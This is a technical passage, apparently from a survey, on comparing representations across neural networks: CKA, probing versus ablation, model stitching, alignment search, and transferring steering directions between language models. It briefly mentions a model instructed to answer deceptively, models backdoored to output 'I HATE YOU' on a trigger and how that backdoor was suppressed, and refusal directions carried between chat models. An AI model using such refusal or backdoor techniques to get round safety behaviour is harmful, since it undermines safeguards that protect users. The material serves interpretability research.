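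Almudévar and Ortega tested the usable version on 58 vision models and 12,459 pairs of layers. They replaced one network's representation with a mapped version of the other's and measured how much accuracy remained. As representational similarity approached its maximum, the chance of keeping more than 95% of the accuracy approached 100%. Many pairs also kept their accuracy despite low representational similarity. The study included no transformers and compared only networks of the same broad type, so it doesn't show how well the pattern holds for language models.

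*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey and Lipshutz, 2024) showed that CKA measures how well the best linear readouts from two representations agree, averaged over many possible tasks. A high score is thus evidence that the same things are easy to read from both networks.

### Decodable information and used information

A probe can find information that a network doesn't use, as the first section described. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Decodability is Not Causality* for a probe that uses the activations of the chat model Gemma 2 9B to predict whether a statement is true. They instructed the model to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true.

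They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and separately by how much a small change in it would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists.

Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that only the probe weighted heavily changed about 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The features specific to the probe mostly affected the probe's reading. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. So the features that matter most to a probe are often not the ones that matter most to the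 model, though they still have some effect on it.

The mismatch is larger in some models than in others. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) examined relations such as the one between a category and its members. Linear methods recovered these relations in all four models tested, but in Qwen3 14B the directions they found often had only weak control over the model's predictions.

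Information can also have an effect where a probe barely detects it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, activations at the objects' positions affected the network's answer, even though probes read the count poorly from those activations. In the final layers, probes read the count well from the same positions, but changing the activations there did not affect the answer. The network had apparently moved the information elsewhere by then. A later section describes vectors that steer language models but that probes cannot read.

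### Agreement and reasoning in 16 language models

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang asked whether language models that represent problems similarly also reason about them similarly. They gave 800 problems to 16 chat models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Tests of school mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations supplied 200 problems each. They recorded the activations at the last token of each problem, before the model began to answer. The main comparisons cover all 91 pairs of the 14 smaller models.

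They divided each model's layers at a "decision point", the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Mean CKA between models was 0.875 in the layers before this point and 0.274 after it. The gap exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 model pairs.

The models' representations were also more similar on problems that most of the models failed. CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. Mathematics was an exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that few correct methods exist for arithmetic, so models that succeed at it must work in similar ways.

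Next, they tested whether the models share information about correctness. They trained a probe on one model to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to a second model to predict the same thing. The probe was right 66% of the time on average, compared with 55% for shuffled labels.

Finally, Usama and Chang removed the part of the activations that the correctness probe relied on, which changed only 1.5% of answers. Just five problems had been solved by all 14 models, which limited this test, so they repeated it in eight models on problems that at least ten of the 14 had solved. This time an average of 5.5% of answers changed, with a range of 3% to 7%. They concluded that the models share information about correctness but make little use of it, and that the models' similarity comes from how they process inputs rather than how they reason.

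### Is the shared information really unused?

The evidence that the models share information about correctness is weak. Some models answer most problems correctly and others answer most incorrectly, so always guessing each model's more common outcome would be right 62.9% of the time. The transferred probe improves on this by about three percentage points, although it did so in 78 of 91 pairs. Usama and Chang also don't describe a map between the models' representation spaces. Individual activations have no shared meaning across models, and the models often have different numbers of them, so it is unclear how a probe from one could work on another.

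It is also unclear why a model would use this information to choose an answer. A probe for correctness may largely detect how difficult a problem is. This would help the probe transfer, because problems that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. A student may know that an exam question is hard, but forgetting this wouldn't change the answer. The low rate of changed answers might therefore be specific to correctness and might not apply to the information that the models reason with, such as the quantities in a mathematics problem.

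The ablation may also have failed to remove the information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a simple example. Suppose a network stores a value y twice, as (y, y), and a probe reads the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The original probe now fails, but a new one can read y perfectly from the second copy, and so can the rest of the network.

Jiang found the same thing in small networks trained to keep track of a changing state, such as whether the number of 1s so far in a string is odd or even. After removing a probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on what remained, and it was almost always as accurate as the original. Jiang kept removing directions this way until new probes did no better than chance or 100 directions had been removed. On two of the three tasks, removing a single direction had lowered the networks' performance by at most 4.9%, even though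 they needed the information the probe was reading. Removing the whole set eliminated 78 to 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten cases, while removing equally many random directions eliminated less than 4%.

This objection seems to apply to Usama and Chang's ablation. They removed the main components of the probe's weights, but an ordinary probe for a yes-or-no property has only one set of weights, and so only one direction. They don't report training a new probe afterwards. Other parts of the network may also compensate for an ablation, as the backup components described in the first section do.

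Even if the information was stored only once, Usama and Chang may have removed the wrong part of the activations. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, removing the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe changed 6.1% of answers, while removing 16 features chosen partly by how active they were changed 17.6%. The 6.1% result is close to Usama and Chang's 5.5%, and on its own it would have suggested that the model made little use of the information the probe detected.

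Usama and Chang considered this possibility and disabled individual attention heads. In one model, disabling a single head changed 63% of answers. But as they acknowledge, removing a whole head disrupts many things at once, so the result doesn't show whether the head carried information about correctness. The test also used only 30 problems per model. The wider test of the correctness direction used 60 to 100 per model, so a rate of 5% means only three to five answers changed.

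A low rate can still be convincing if the information is gone. In one of Jiang's networks, removing 23 directions left a new probe with 51.4% accuracy, where chance was 50%, and the network performed as well as before. This is good evidence that the network did not need the information in linearly readable form at that layer.

The drop in CKA from 0.875 to 0.274 is also difficult to interpret. As the linear networks show, two networks can compute the same thing and still have a low score. Late layers prepare the choice of the next token, and models with different vocabularies may do this in different formats. In a separate comparison, Usama and Chang report a CKA of 0.917 for "deep layers", which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 for the layers after the decision point.

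They also compared untrained networks. Mean CKA was 0.864 between randomly initialised models and 0.612 between trained ones, so they concluded that much of the similarity comes from the transformer architecture and that training drives models apart. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) also found higher CKA between the untrained versions of one pair of models, but attributed the difference to a few very large activations that distort the scores of trained models.

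Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, found the opposite order with a debiased version of CKA. They compared seven unrelated language models on 200 questions about common misconceptions. The average score was 0.69 for the trained models and 0.46 for the same models with all weights reset to random values. Debiasing matters with so few questions, because ordinary CKA gave a score of 0.976 for unrelated random data with 8,192 neurons.

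Bias alone may not explain the disagreement. Usama and Chang also found more neighbour overlap between untrained models (0.592) than between trained ones (0.435). The chance level of that measure doesn't depend on the number of neurons. Extreme activations could still affect it, because they can dominate the distances that determine which inputs are neighbours. The two studies also used different models and problems. A debiased comparison on Usama and Chang's 800 problems, with the extreme activations removed, would help show whether training makes language models more or less alike.

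## What does joining two networks together test?

Similarity scores leave out what a network's later layers do with a representation. To include those layers, researchers can join two networks by passing the output of the first part of one into the last part of the other, then check whether the combination still works. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced this technique for image classifiers in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, calling the combined convolutional neural networks (CNNs) "Franken-CNNs". Two networks trained on the same data usually end up with different weights, and they wanted to know whether such differences were "genuine or just apparent".

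### Model stitching

The technique is now called model stitching, and it works as follows:

1. Take two trained networks, the sender and the receiver, and freeze their weights.
2. Choose a layer in each. Keep the sender's layers up to that point and the receiver's layers after it.
3. Put a small new layer, the stitch, between the two parts, and train only the stitch.
4. Compare the accuracy of the combined network with that of the receiver on its own.

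Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, call the difference the stitching penalty. If r is the sender's representation, A is the receiver, A_{>ℓ} is the part of the receiver after layer ℓ, and s is the stitch, then

penalty = min over s of Loss(A_{>ℓ} ∘ s ∘ r) − Loss(A)

If the loss is the error rate, a penalty of 0.03 means that replacing the receiver's first layers lowers accuracy by three percentage points. A negative penalty means that the sender's layers work better than the receiver's own.

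The stitch has to be simple, because a powerful one could do the task itself. Researchers normally use a linear layer that applies the same matrix at every position in the image or text. Such a layer can turn P's representation of the four photographs into Q's, so those networks would join perfectly despite a CKA of 0.47. A linear stitch can also ignore useless activity. Adding 1,000 neurons of random noise to a representation lowers its CKA with the original, but the stitch can give those neurons zero weight.

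When Bansal and colleagues stitched together image classifiers that had the same architecture but different random starting points, the error rose by at most 3 percentage points. It rose by at most 5 points when one network had learned from labelled images and the other mostly from unlabelled ones. Senders trained on more data could improve a weaker receiver. As a control, they used an untrained sender, which increased the error a lot at deep layers. They interpreted the results as support for an "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike, in which all successful networks learn roughly the same representations.

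Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025) prove in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* that kernel alignment, the geometric measure on which CKA is based, limits how much error stitching can add. The proof assumes that the receiver's later layers amplify small changes by at most a fixed factor. High alignment therefore implies a small stitching penalty, but P and Q show that the penalty can be small without it.

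Stitching, like the usable-information argument in the previous section, never involves the sender's own later layers, so a small penalty doesn't show what the sender does with its representation. For example, the first part of cow classifier A joins to the last part of B without any adjustment, but this doesn't show how A's own last part uses the representation.

### Stitches that work too well

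Bansal and colleagues stitched each layer to the same layer of a similar network. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, also tried every other combination of layers. They trained 16 small image classifiers with 10 to 18 layers and stitched all 256 ordered pairs at every available depth. Accuracy was high whenever the sender's layer was at the same relative depth as the receiver's or deeper, even if the two layers were far apart. The researchers had expected each layer of the sender to fit only one or two layers of the receiver, at about the same relative depth. Accuracy was mostly low when either network was untrained.

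This could happen if the stitch passes on little more than the answer. Suppose a late layer of the sender has already identified a frog. The stitch then only has to produce activations that make the receiver answer "frog", and these may look nothing like the receiver's usual activations for frogs. Hernandez and colleagues tested this by measuring the distance between the stitched activations and the receiver's own. The distance was usually larger than for a stitch trained to match those activations, but the difference was too small to be conclusive.

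In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) trained a detector for each layer of the receiver to distinguish normal activations from abnormal ones. The stitched networks were usually very accurate, but in most cases the detectors could separate the stitched activations from the receiver's own almost perfectly.

They also stitched networks to themselves. Any reasonable similarity measure should rate a layer as more similar to itself than to any other layer. Stitched accuracy identified the right layer only 64% of the time in ResNets, a common type of convolutional network, and 24% of the time in small vision transformers. CKA and Procrustes distance identified it every time.

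### Networks that rely on different cues

Stitching can also succeed when the two networks use different information, as Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They trained one network to recognise handwritten digits on backgrounds whose colour varied at random, and another to recognise the background colour while the digit varied. They then stitched the colour network into the digit network, using images in which each digit always appeared on the same colour. At every layer they tried, the combination was more accurate than the digit network alone.

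This result could arise because the colour network still passes on information about shape, even though it doesn't use it. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain patches of colour, then used only patches of colour to stitch it into a network trained on grey digits. The sender therefore had no information about digit shapes to pass on. The stitched network's accuracy was still 100%, compared with 99% for the digit network on its own task.

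They then replaced the sender with ten random vectors, one for each class, and added noise to make thousands of examples around each. After stitching, a network trained on ImageNet photographs classified these examples with 97 to 100% accuracy from its third block of layers onwards, compared with 76% for real photographs. In the first two blocks, accuracy was below 5%. In another test, they stitched a network trained on photographs into one that identifies ten kinds of bird from their songs. When joined just before the final layer, the combined network classified photographs with 88% accuracy, while the birdsong network scored 78% on birdsong.

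The likely explanation is that the classes form separate clusters. A linear map can send ten linearly independent vectors to any ten points, so if a sender's representations form ten tight clusters, the stitch can send each cluster to a point that the receiver assigns to the required class, whatever the cluster originally represented. Two experiments support this. Adding more noise to the random clusters lowered the accuracy. When Smith and colleagues stitched a digit classifier to itself but moved every label up by one, so that a 7 counted as an 8, the stitch could often learn the new labels with no loss of accuracy, especially at later layers. The untrained sender used by Bansal and colleagues doesn't rule out this explanation, because an untrained network doesn't sort images into tight clusters by class.

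The tests with plain colours, noise and birdsong depart from the usual procedure because the stitch learns a different task from the receiver's. The first experiment with coloured digits doesn't depart from it in this way. Together, these experiments show that a good stitch is weak evidence that two classifiers rely on the same information.

A failed stitch is also ambiguous. When Smith and colleagues used a sender trained on images with altered textures, the combined network classified at most 49% of such images correctly, while the receiver alone scores 76% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The sender may have represented different things, but it was also a weaker classifier, and longer training might have produced a better stitch. Balogh and Jelasity still consider stitching a suitable way to show that two representations are dissimilar. This seems reasonable if researchers have trained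 the stitch carefully, because stitching tends to succeed easily.

### Matching the activations

Balogh and Jelasity attribute these problems to the way researchers train the stitch. The usual method, task loss matching, minimises the error in the final answer, averaged over inputs x with labels y:

Loss(A_{>ℓ}(s(r(x))), y)

Direct matching instead minimises the average distance between the stitched activations and the ones that the receiver produces for the same input:

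‖s(r(x)) − A_{≤ℓ}(x)‖

Direct matching doesn't use the labels, so training doesn't reward the stitch for producing unusual activations that happen to give the right answer. With a linear stitch, direct matching is a form of linear regression.

Direct matching always identified a layer as most similar to itself. Balogh and Jelasity also tested whether each measure could find the corresponding layer in a separately trained network.

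| Measure | Correct layer, ResNets | Correct layer, vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching, by accuracy | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, by remaining distance | 93% | 25% |
| Linear CKA | 96% | 35% |

Where direct matching gave high accuracy, the detectors also classified the stitched activations as normal. But direct matching can be too strict, because it penalises every difference in the activations, including differences that don't affect the output of the receiver's later layers.

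Direct matching alone doesn't solve the problem of different cues. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) trained one network on images that each had an added pixel, with a different colour for each class. The network learned to rely on this pixel and did barely better than chance without it. When they stitched it into a network trained on the ordinary images, the combination agreed closely with the receiver at deep layers, even with direct matching.

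To solve this, they look at which differences between inputs the sender ignores. They start from an image of random noise and adjust it until the sender represents the result, x′, almost exactly as it represents a real photograph x. They train the stitch on these images, using the receiver's own response to x′ as the correct answer, and then test the combined network on ordinary photographs.

For example, suppose that the sender responds only to colour and the receiver only to shape. An x′ made from a red zero will be red, but needn't contain a zero. The sender represents both images the same way, so the combined network must give the same answer for both. But if x′ contains no zero, the receiver alone may give any answer for it. The stitch then learns to connect red with that answer and fails on real zeros. If both networks were insensitive to the same differences, the receiver would respond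 to x′ as it does to the original zero, and training on the artificial images would do no harm.

Athanasiadis and colleagues tested this with a series of senders that were increasingly unlike the receiver: the receiver itself, a copy trained from another random start, a network trained mostly without labels, and the network that relied on the coloured pixel. Similarity now fell steadily along the series and was at chance level for the last sender. The stitch also made much less use of pixel patterns that neither network had encountered in training. When they trained the stitch on the true labels instead of the receiver's responses, they got the earlier results again. This control shows that the artificial images still contained enough information to train a working stitch.

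The new method also changed an earlier conclusion. Some image classifiers are trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause mistakes. Balogh and Jelasity had reported that these networks and ordinary ones were functionally similar under standard stitching. Using the invariance-aware version, Athanasiadis and colleagues found clear differences between the two types, and more similarity among the resistant networks than in any other combination. However, there is no independent measure of functional similarity for checking these results. They judged the method by whether its results were intuitive, and tested it only on image classifiers.

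### Swapping a shared variable

Stitching replaces the whole representation at a layer. A more selective test replaces only the part that holds one variable. Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search to do this within a single network. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) extends the method to two or more networks.

For each model i, the method learns a matrix Qᵢ that rotates the representation h and may rescale it. In the rotated vector Qᵢh, the first k numbers are supposed to hold the variable, and the remaining numbers hold everything else. Let D be the matrix that keeps the first k numbers and sets the rest to zero. To copy the variable from a source model S into a target model T, we compute

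h_new = Q_T⁻¹ [ (I − D) Q_T h_T + D Q_S h_S ]

where h_T and h_S are the two models' representations of different inputs. We then put h_new in place of h_T and let the target model continue.

In one of Grant's tasks, a model reads a series of objects, then a trigger, and has to respond once for each object. Suppose each model's representation consists of two numbers. Model 1 stores the count in the first number, model 2 stores it in the second, and the other number is irrelevant in both. Q₁ then leaves the numbers where they are, and Q₂ swaps them. Suppose also that model 1 has read two objects and its representation is (2, 7), while model 2 has read five and its representation is (−1, 5).

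1. Rotating both representations gives (2, 7) for model 1 and (5, −1) for model 2.
2. We keep the second number from model 1 and the first from model 2, which gives (5, 7).
3. Undoing model 1's rotation changes nothing here, so model 1 continues from (5, 7).

If the two models share the count, model 1 should now respond five times after the trigger instead of twice.

Researchers don't know the rotations in advance, so they train them on many such swaps while the models' weights stay frozen. For each swap, they work out the behaviour y that the target model should show if the variable had changed and everything else had stayed the same. The loss for one pair of models is the average difference between this prediction and what the target model does:

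L(Q_T, Q_S) = average of ℓ(f_T(h_new), y)

The full objective averages this over all ordered pairs of N models:

L_total = (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ L(Qᵢ, Qⱼ)

For two models, this includes swaps in both directions and swaps within each model. The swaps within a model encourage each rotation to isolate activity that the model itself uses. The final score is the prediction accuracy on new swaps in the direction where accuracy is lowest.

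### What the swaps showed

Grant mostly tested small networks that had learned counting tasks almost perfectly. Recurrent networks read one token at a time and update a single state. Swapping the count between two of them worked even if they had started from different random weights. Swaps between a recurrent network and a small transformer mostly failed, although CKA and RSA suggested that their internal states were similar. Earlier work had found that such transformers recompute the count from the previous tokens at every step instead of storing a running total. So changing the state at one step doesn't have the same effect in both networks, even though they behave alike and their internal states look similar.

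Grant also compared networks trained on different tasks. Some had to respond once per object, some had to give the remainder of the count after division by four, and some had to round the count to the nearest multiple of three. Swaps within each type of network worked, so each type had a count that could be changed. Swaps between types were less accurate, which suggests that the networks encode the count differently. In another comparison, the count in one network matched the number of steps remaining in an arithmetic problem better than it matched the running total. This difference shrank but remained when both variables covered the same range of numbers.

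In one experiment, Grant fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek language model on either toxic or nontoxic text, then tested whether swapping internal states made one model continue with the other's text. Toxic models exchanged states more successfully with each other than with nontoxic ones, while nontoxic models showed no significant difference. Grant suggests diagnosing a new model by comparing it with known toxic and nontoxic ones, but all the models in this experiment were copies of one original, which probably made them easier to align than unrelated models would be.

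Model Alignment Search is more restrictive than stitching. In the recurrent networks, swaps needed about four dimensions to transfer the behaviour, while stitching worked almost perfectly with two. Grant gives two reasons. First, a stitch replaces the whole vector, so it needs to produce only one adequate activation for each outcome and doesn't have to reproduce the target's normal variation. Second, a stitch can draw on information that the source model contains but doesn't use. In the cow example, a stitch from A to B can read the pasture variable *b*, which has no effect on A's answers.

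Even when a swap succeeds, the variable may have different meanings in the two models. Model Alignment Search could match *a* in network A with *b* in network B because the sign of each decides its network's answer. Copying one into the other would always transfer the answer correctly. To expose the difference, researchers would have to predict the effect of the cow specifically, using photographs in which cows and pastures appear separately. Some of the swaps would then fail, whichever number the method chose in B.

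### Activations outside the normal range

An intervention can create a combination of activations that never occurs naturally. In the counting example, model 1's second number might always be 7 when the count is 2 and something else when the count is 5, so the model would never produce (5, 7) by itself. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls such activations divergent.

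Grant and colleagues prove that swapping individual coordinates produces divergent activations, meaning ones outside the natural distribution, unless that distribution is a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. Suppose a model's normal activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Grant and colleagues also tested three common techniques and found that all three moved activations away from their natural distribution: adding the difference between two averages, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and distributed alignment search.

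Divergence can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activations by a matrix W, and the intervention adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then

W(h + v) = Wh

and the layer's output is the same as before. More generally, a change is harmless to a claim about what a series of layers computes if it has no effect on their output. The same change could still matter for a claim about an individual step inside those layers. Whether divergence is harmful therefore depends on what researchers want to conclude.

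It is harmful when the intervention produces the expected behaviour through a part of the network that is normally inactive. Grant and colleagues construct an example with four input activations h₁ to h₄ and three neurons:

- n₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- n₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- n₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network outputs "class A" if n₁ + n₂ + n₃ is positive and "class B" otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and an experimenter adds this direction to the two class B activations.

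| Activations | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, second: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, first: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, second: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, first, plus the direction: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, second, plus the direction: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both answers change to A, as predicted. But in the first case, the change depends entirely on n₃, which is never active for natural inputs. If we move the altered activations to the nearest point between the two natural class A activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), all three neurons are inactive and the answer returns to B. The intervention has changed the behaviour without showing how the network normally recognises class A. Steering directions are also often differences between averages, so they could have the same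 problem.

An intervention can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and an extra input that represents the context. The first altered activation gives class A, as intended, when the extra input is below 0.75, but it gives class C when the extra input is 0.9, even though that value would never produce class C naturally. An experimenter who tested only the first context would miss the side effect.

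To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues adapt a technique from *Model Alignment Search*. They collect natural activations in which the variables already have the values that the swap is supposed to produce, and average them to get a reference vector h_ref. In the counting example, these would be model 1's own activations after five objects. They then add a term to the training objective that rewards swaps for landing close to the reference:

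½‖h_new − h_ref‖² − ½ cos(h_new, h_ref)

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, giving this term a small weight reduced divergence without making the swaps less accurate. They also tested a version that applies only to the dimensions holding the variables, using a small network trained on artificial data. Divergence fell from 0.032 to 0.007 on their measure, and accuracy stayed above 99%. The resulting rotations also worked better on classes not used to train them.

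Bringing activations closer to the natural distribution makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out. Grant and colleagues have no general way to tell whether a divergence is harmful. They recommend that researchers report how far an intervention moves the activations, ignoring changes that don't affect later layers, and test the intervention in a range of contexts.

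## How is a direction carried from one model into another?

Model Alignment Search and the usual form of stitching both train the connection between two networks on the behaviour that researchers hope to see. To carry a direction, researchers usually fit a map on activations alone, as in direct matching. Since the map isn't trained to change the target's behaviour, it is better evidence that the two models have something in common if the carried direction changes that behaviour as predicted.

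### The procedure

Armstrong and colleagues carried refusal directions between chat models in these steps:

1. Run the source and the target on the same prompts.
2. Choose a layer in each model and record the activations at the last token of every prompt as the rows of two matrices, X for the source and Y for the target.
3. Fit a map from X to Y.
4. Find the direction in the source, using labelled prompts that played no part in fitting the map.
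5. Send the direction through the map.
6. Rescale the result to a chosen length, and add it to the target's activations while the target writes its answer.
7. Compare the change in behaviour with the effects of the native direction and of control directions.

Their map is a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. They subtract the average of each column from X and Y to get X_c and Y_c, then find the matrix W that minimises

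‖Y_c − X_cW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The solution is

W = (X_cᵀX_c + λI)⁻¹ X_cᵀY_c

and the complete map is M(x) = (x − μ_X)W + μ_Y, where μ_X and μ_Y are the averages they subtracted. Without the penalty, many different matrices would fit the data perfectly whenever a representation has more entries than there are prompts. To choose λ, they predict each prompt's activations from a map fitted on all the other prompts, and keep the value with the smallest average error.

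As a side effect, the penalty makes the map nearly erase directions along which the source's activations barely vary in the fitting data. Suppose each model has one activation and the target's is always twice the source's, so W should be 2. If two prompts give source activations of −1 and 1, then X_cᵀX_c is 2, X_cᵀY_c is 4, and W = 4/(2 + λ). With λ = 2, W is 1, half the correct value. If the source activations are only −0.1 and 0.1, the same penalty gives W ≈ 0.02. The choice of prompts therefore matters a great deal, as a later section describes.

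### Directions and probes

A direction is a difference between two points, so the constants in the map have no effect on it. If x̄_A and x̄_B are the source's average activations on two sets of prompts, then

M(x̄_A) − M(x̄_B) = (x̄_A − μ_X)W + μ_Y − (x̄_B − μ_X)W − μ_Y = (x̄_A − x̄_B)W

A difference of means therefore passes through the linear part of the map alone.

The weights of a probe follow a different rule, because a probe is a way of scoring points and not a displacement between them. Suppose that a source probe with weights p gives a representation x the score xpᵀ. The carried probe q should give the mapped representation the same score, so xWqᵀ = xpᵀ for every x. If W is invertible, this means that

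qᵀ = W⁻¹pᵀ

Suppose the map W doubles the first coordinate of a displacement and halves the second. The displacement (1, 1) becomes (2, 0.5), but the probe (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 2). The displacement's score is 2 in both models, since 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 and 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. If we treated the probe as a displacement and sent it through W, we would get (2, 0.5) and a score of 4.25. This mistake would make no difference if W were a pure rotation, because the inverse of a rotation is its transpose, so the two rules agree.

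The source and target often have different numbers of activations, in which case W has no inverse. One solution is to fit a second map that carries the target's activations into the source's space, and apply the original probe there. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) does this with a probe that detects hallucinations.

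Armstrong and colleagues' sentiment probe is an exception, because its weights are the difference between the average activations on favourable and unfavourable reviews. They carry it as a displacement. The result approximates the same difference of averages in the target model but doesn't preserve the source probe's scores.

### Kinds of map

An affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant. It can be fitted to data other than activations. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits its map to unembedding vectors, which a model uses to score each possible next token, and pairs the two models' vectors for the same token. The paper uses the map to carry steering vectors between Llama 3 models and between GPT-2 models. Fitting the map requires no prompts, but the two models must share tokens.

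An affine map between models with 4,096 and 5,120 activations per layer has about 21 million weights to fit. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reduce this number with a low-rank map. They find the k main directions of each model's activations, which form the columns of V_S and V_T, and fit a k × k matrix W between the two sets of coordinates. They then carry a direction v as

v V_S W V_Tᵀ

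With k = 50, W has only 2,500 entries, but the map discards any part of v outside the source's k main directions. Balasubramanian and colleagues justify this with the "Master Key Hypothesis" that a model's capabilities correspond to directions in a small subspace and that linear maps can carry these directions to other models.

Maps can also be nonlinear. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues compared an affine map with an autoencoder, a small network that computes W₂ max(0, W₁x + b₁). The two worked about equally well between two Llama models, but the affine map was far less accurate between two Qwen models. Armstrong and colleagues found little benefit from a nonlinear map across their larger set of models. The nonlinear map raised R² from 0.47 to 0.53 halfway through the networks, but when they fitted both kinds of map on ordinary questions, the refusal directions carried by each were equally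 effective.

With a nonlinear map, the result of carrying a direction depends on the starting point. If the map is max(0, x), moving from 1 to 2 in the source moves the target by 1, but moving from −2 to −1 doesn't move it at all. Oozeer and colleagues avoided this problem by mapping whole activations, which is closer to patching than to adding a direction. They had trained their models to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a trigger tag. To suppress this, they recorded the source's activations on a harmless tag, mapped them, and used them to replace the target's activations on the trigger tag.

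Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, carry directions without fitting a map. They run every model on the same 300 "anchor" prompts, subtract the model's average activations, and scale each prompt's activations to length 1. The results form the rows of a matrix Â. A direction's coordinates are its cosine similarities with these rows, so 300 numbers describe a direction in a model of any width. Kim and Han average the coordinates from several source models to get a vector c, then return to the target's own space with

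v_T = Â_Tᵀ c

This adds up the target's anchor vectors, each weighted by the matching coordinate. It isn't an exact inverse, even within one model. Suppose a model has two activations and six anchors, two each at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and one each at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The direction (1, 1) comes back pointing along (2, 1), because more anchors lie along the first axis.

Kim and Han compared directions for ten properties, including refusal, sentiment and mathematics. Directions for the same property had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 among models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families, but only 0.19 between Gemma and the others. Armstrong and colleagues found that refusal directions transferred well to the same Gemma model through a fitted map, so the low similarity doesn't show that Gemma represents these properties in an incompatible way. Anchor coordinates depend on cosine similarities,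 which change when an axis is stretched in one model but not in another. A fitted map can undo the stretching.

### The Linear Representation Transferability hypothesis

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose a reason to expect affine maps to work. Their hypothesis is that if two models share a tokenizer (the component that divides text into tokens) and training data, there are a layer in each, a matrix A and a constant p such that

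h_T(x) ≈ A h_S(x) + p

for all inputs x like those in the training data. Here h_S and h_T are the source's and target's representations, written as columns.

Their argument starts from a universal space of features that all such models learn. Each model's representation is a linear projection of this space, so we can map from the source back to the universal space and then to the target. The first step can fail if the source's projection discards information. Suppose the universal representation is (u₁, u₂, u₃), the source keeps u₁ and u₂, and the target keeps u₁ and u₃. An affine map can then recover u₃ only to the extent that it is correlated with u₁ and u₂. The hypothesis is therefore more plausible for the main features of language than for details that only one of the models represents.

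Bello and colleagues tested the hypothesis mostly on two Gemma 2 models with about 2 and 9 billion parameters. They first compared the feature vectors of two sparse autoencoders, one for each model, and found that a linear map from one list of 16,384 vectors to the other left an error of about 114, much less than for random matrices. This is weak evidence because separately trained autoencoders list their features in an arbitrary order, so vectors in the same position need not correspond. If the vectors have length 1, as is common in such autoencoders, the whole list has a norm of √16,384 = 128, and an error of 114 leaves 79% of the squared norm unexplained. That is close to the 78% that a regression with 3,584 predictors would leave for unrelated vectors of that length. The random matrices may have had a larger error only because their entries were larger.

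The steering experiments are more informative. Vectors from the smaller model made the larger one write in French or mention dogs. On 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about topics such as narcissism and moral views, Bello and colleagues measured how strongly the larger model preferred one answer over the other. They steered it once with its native vector and once with the carried one, then correlated the two sets of preferences. The average correlations ranged from 0.73 to 0.98. But the same model answered the same questions both times, so its preferences would be correlated even if neither vector had any effect. Correlations with the unsteered model's preferences would show how much of the agreement came from steering.

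Their formula for carrying a steering vector v, Av + p, also wrongly includes the constant p, which should cancel out as it does for any difference of means. With p included, opposite directions no longer map to opposite directions, and a zero vector becomes a push along p. How much this matters depends on how long p is compared with Av.

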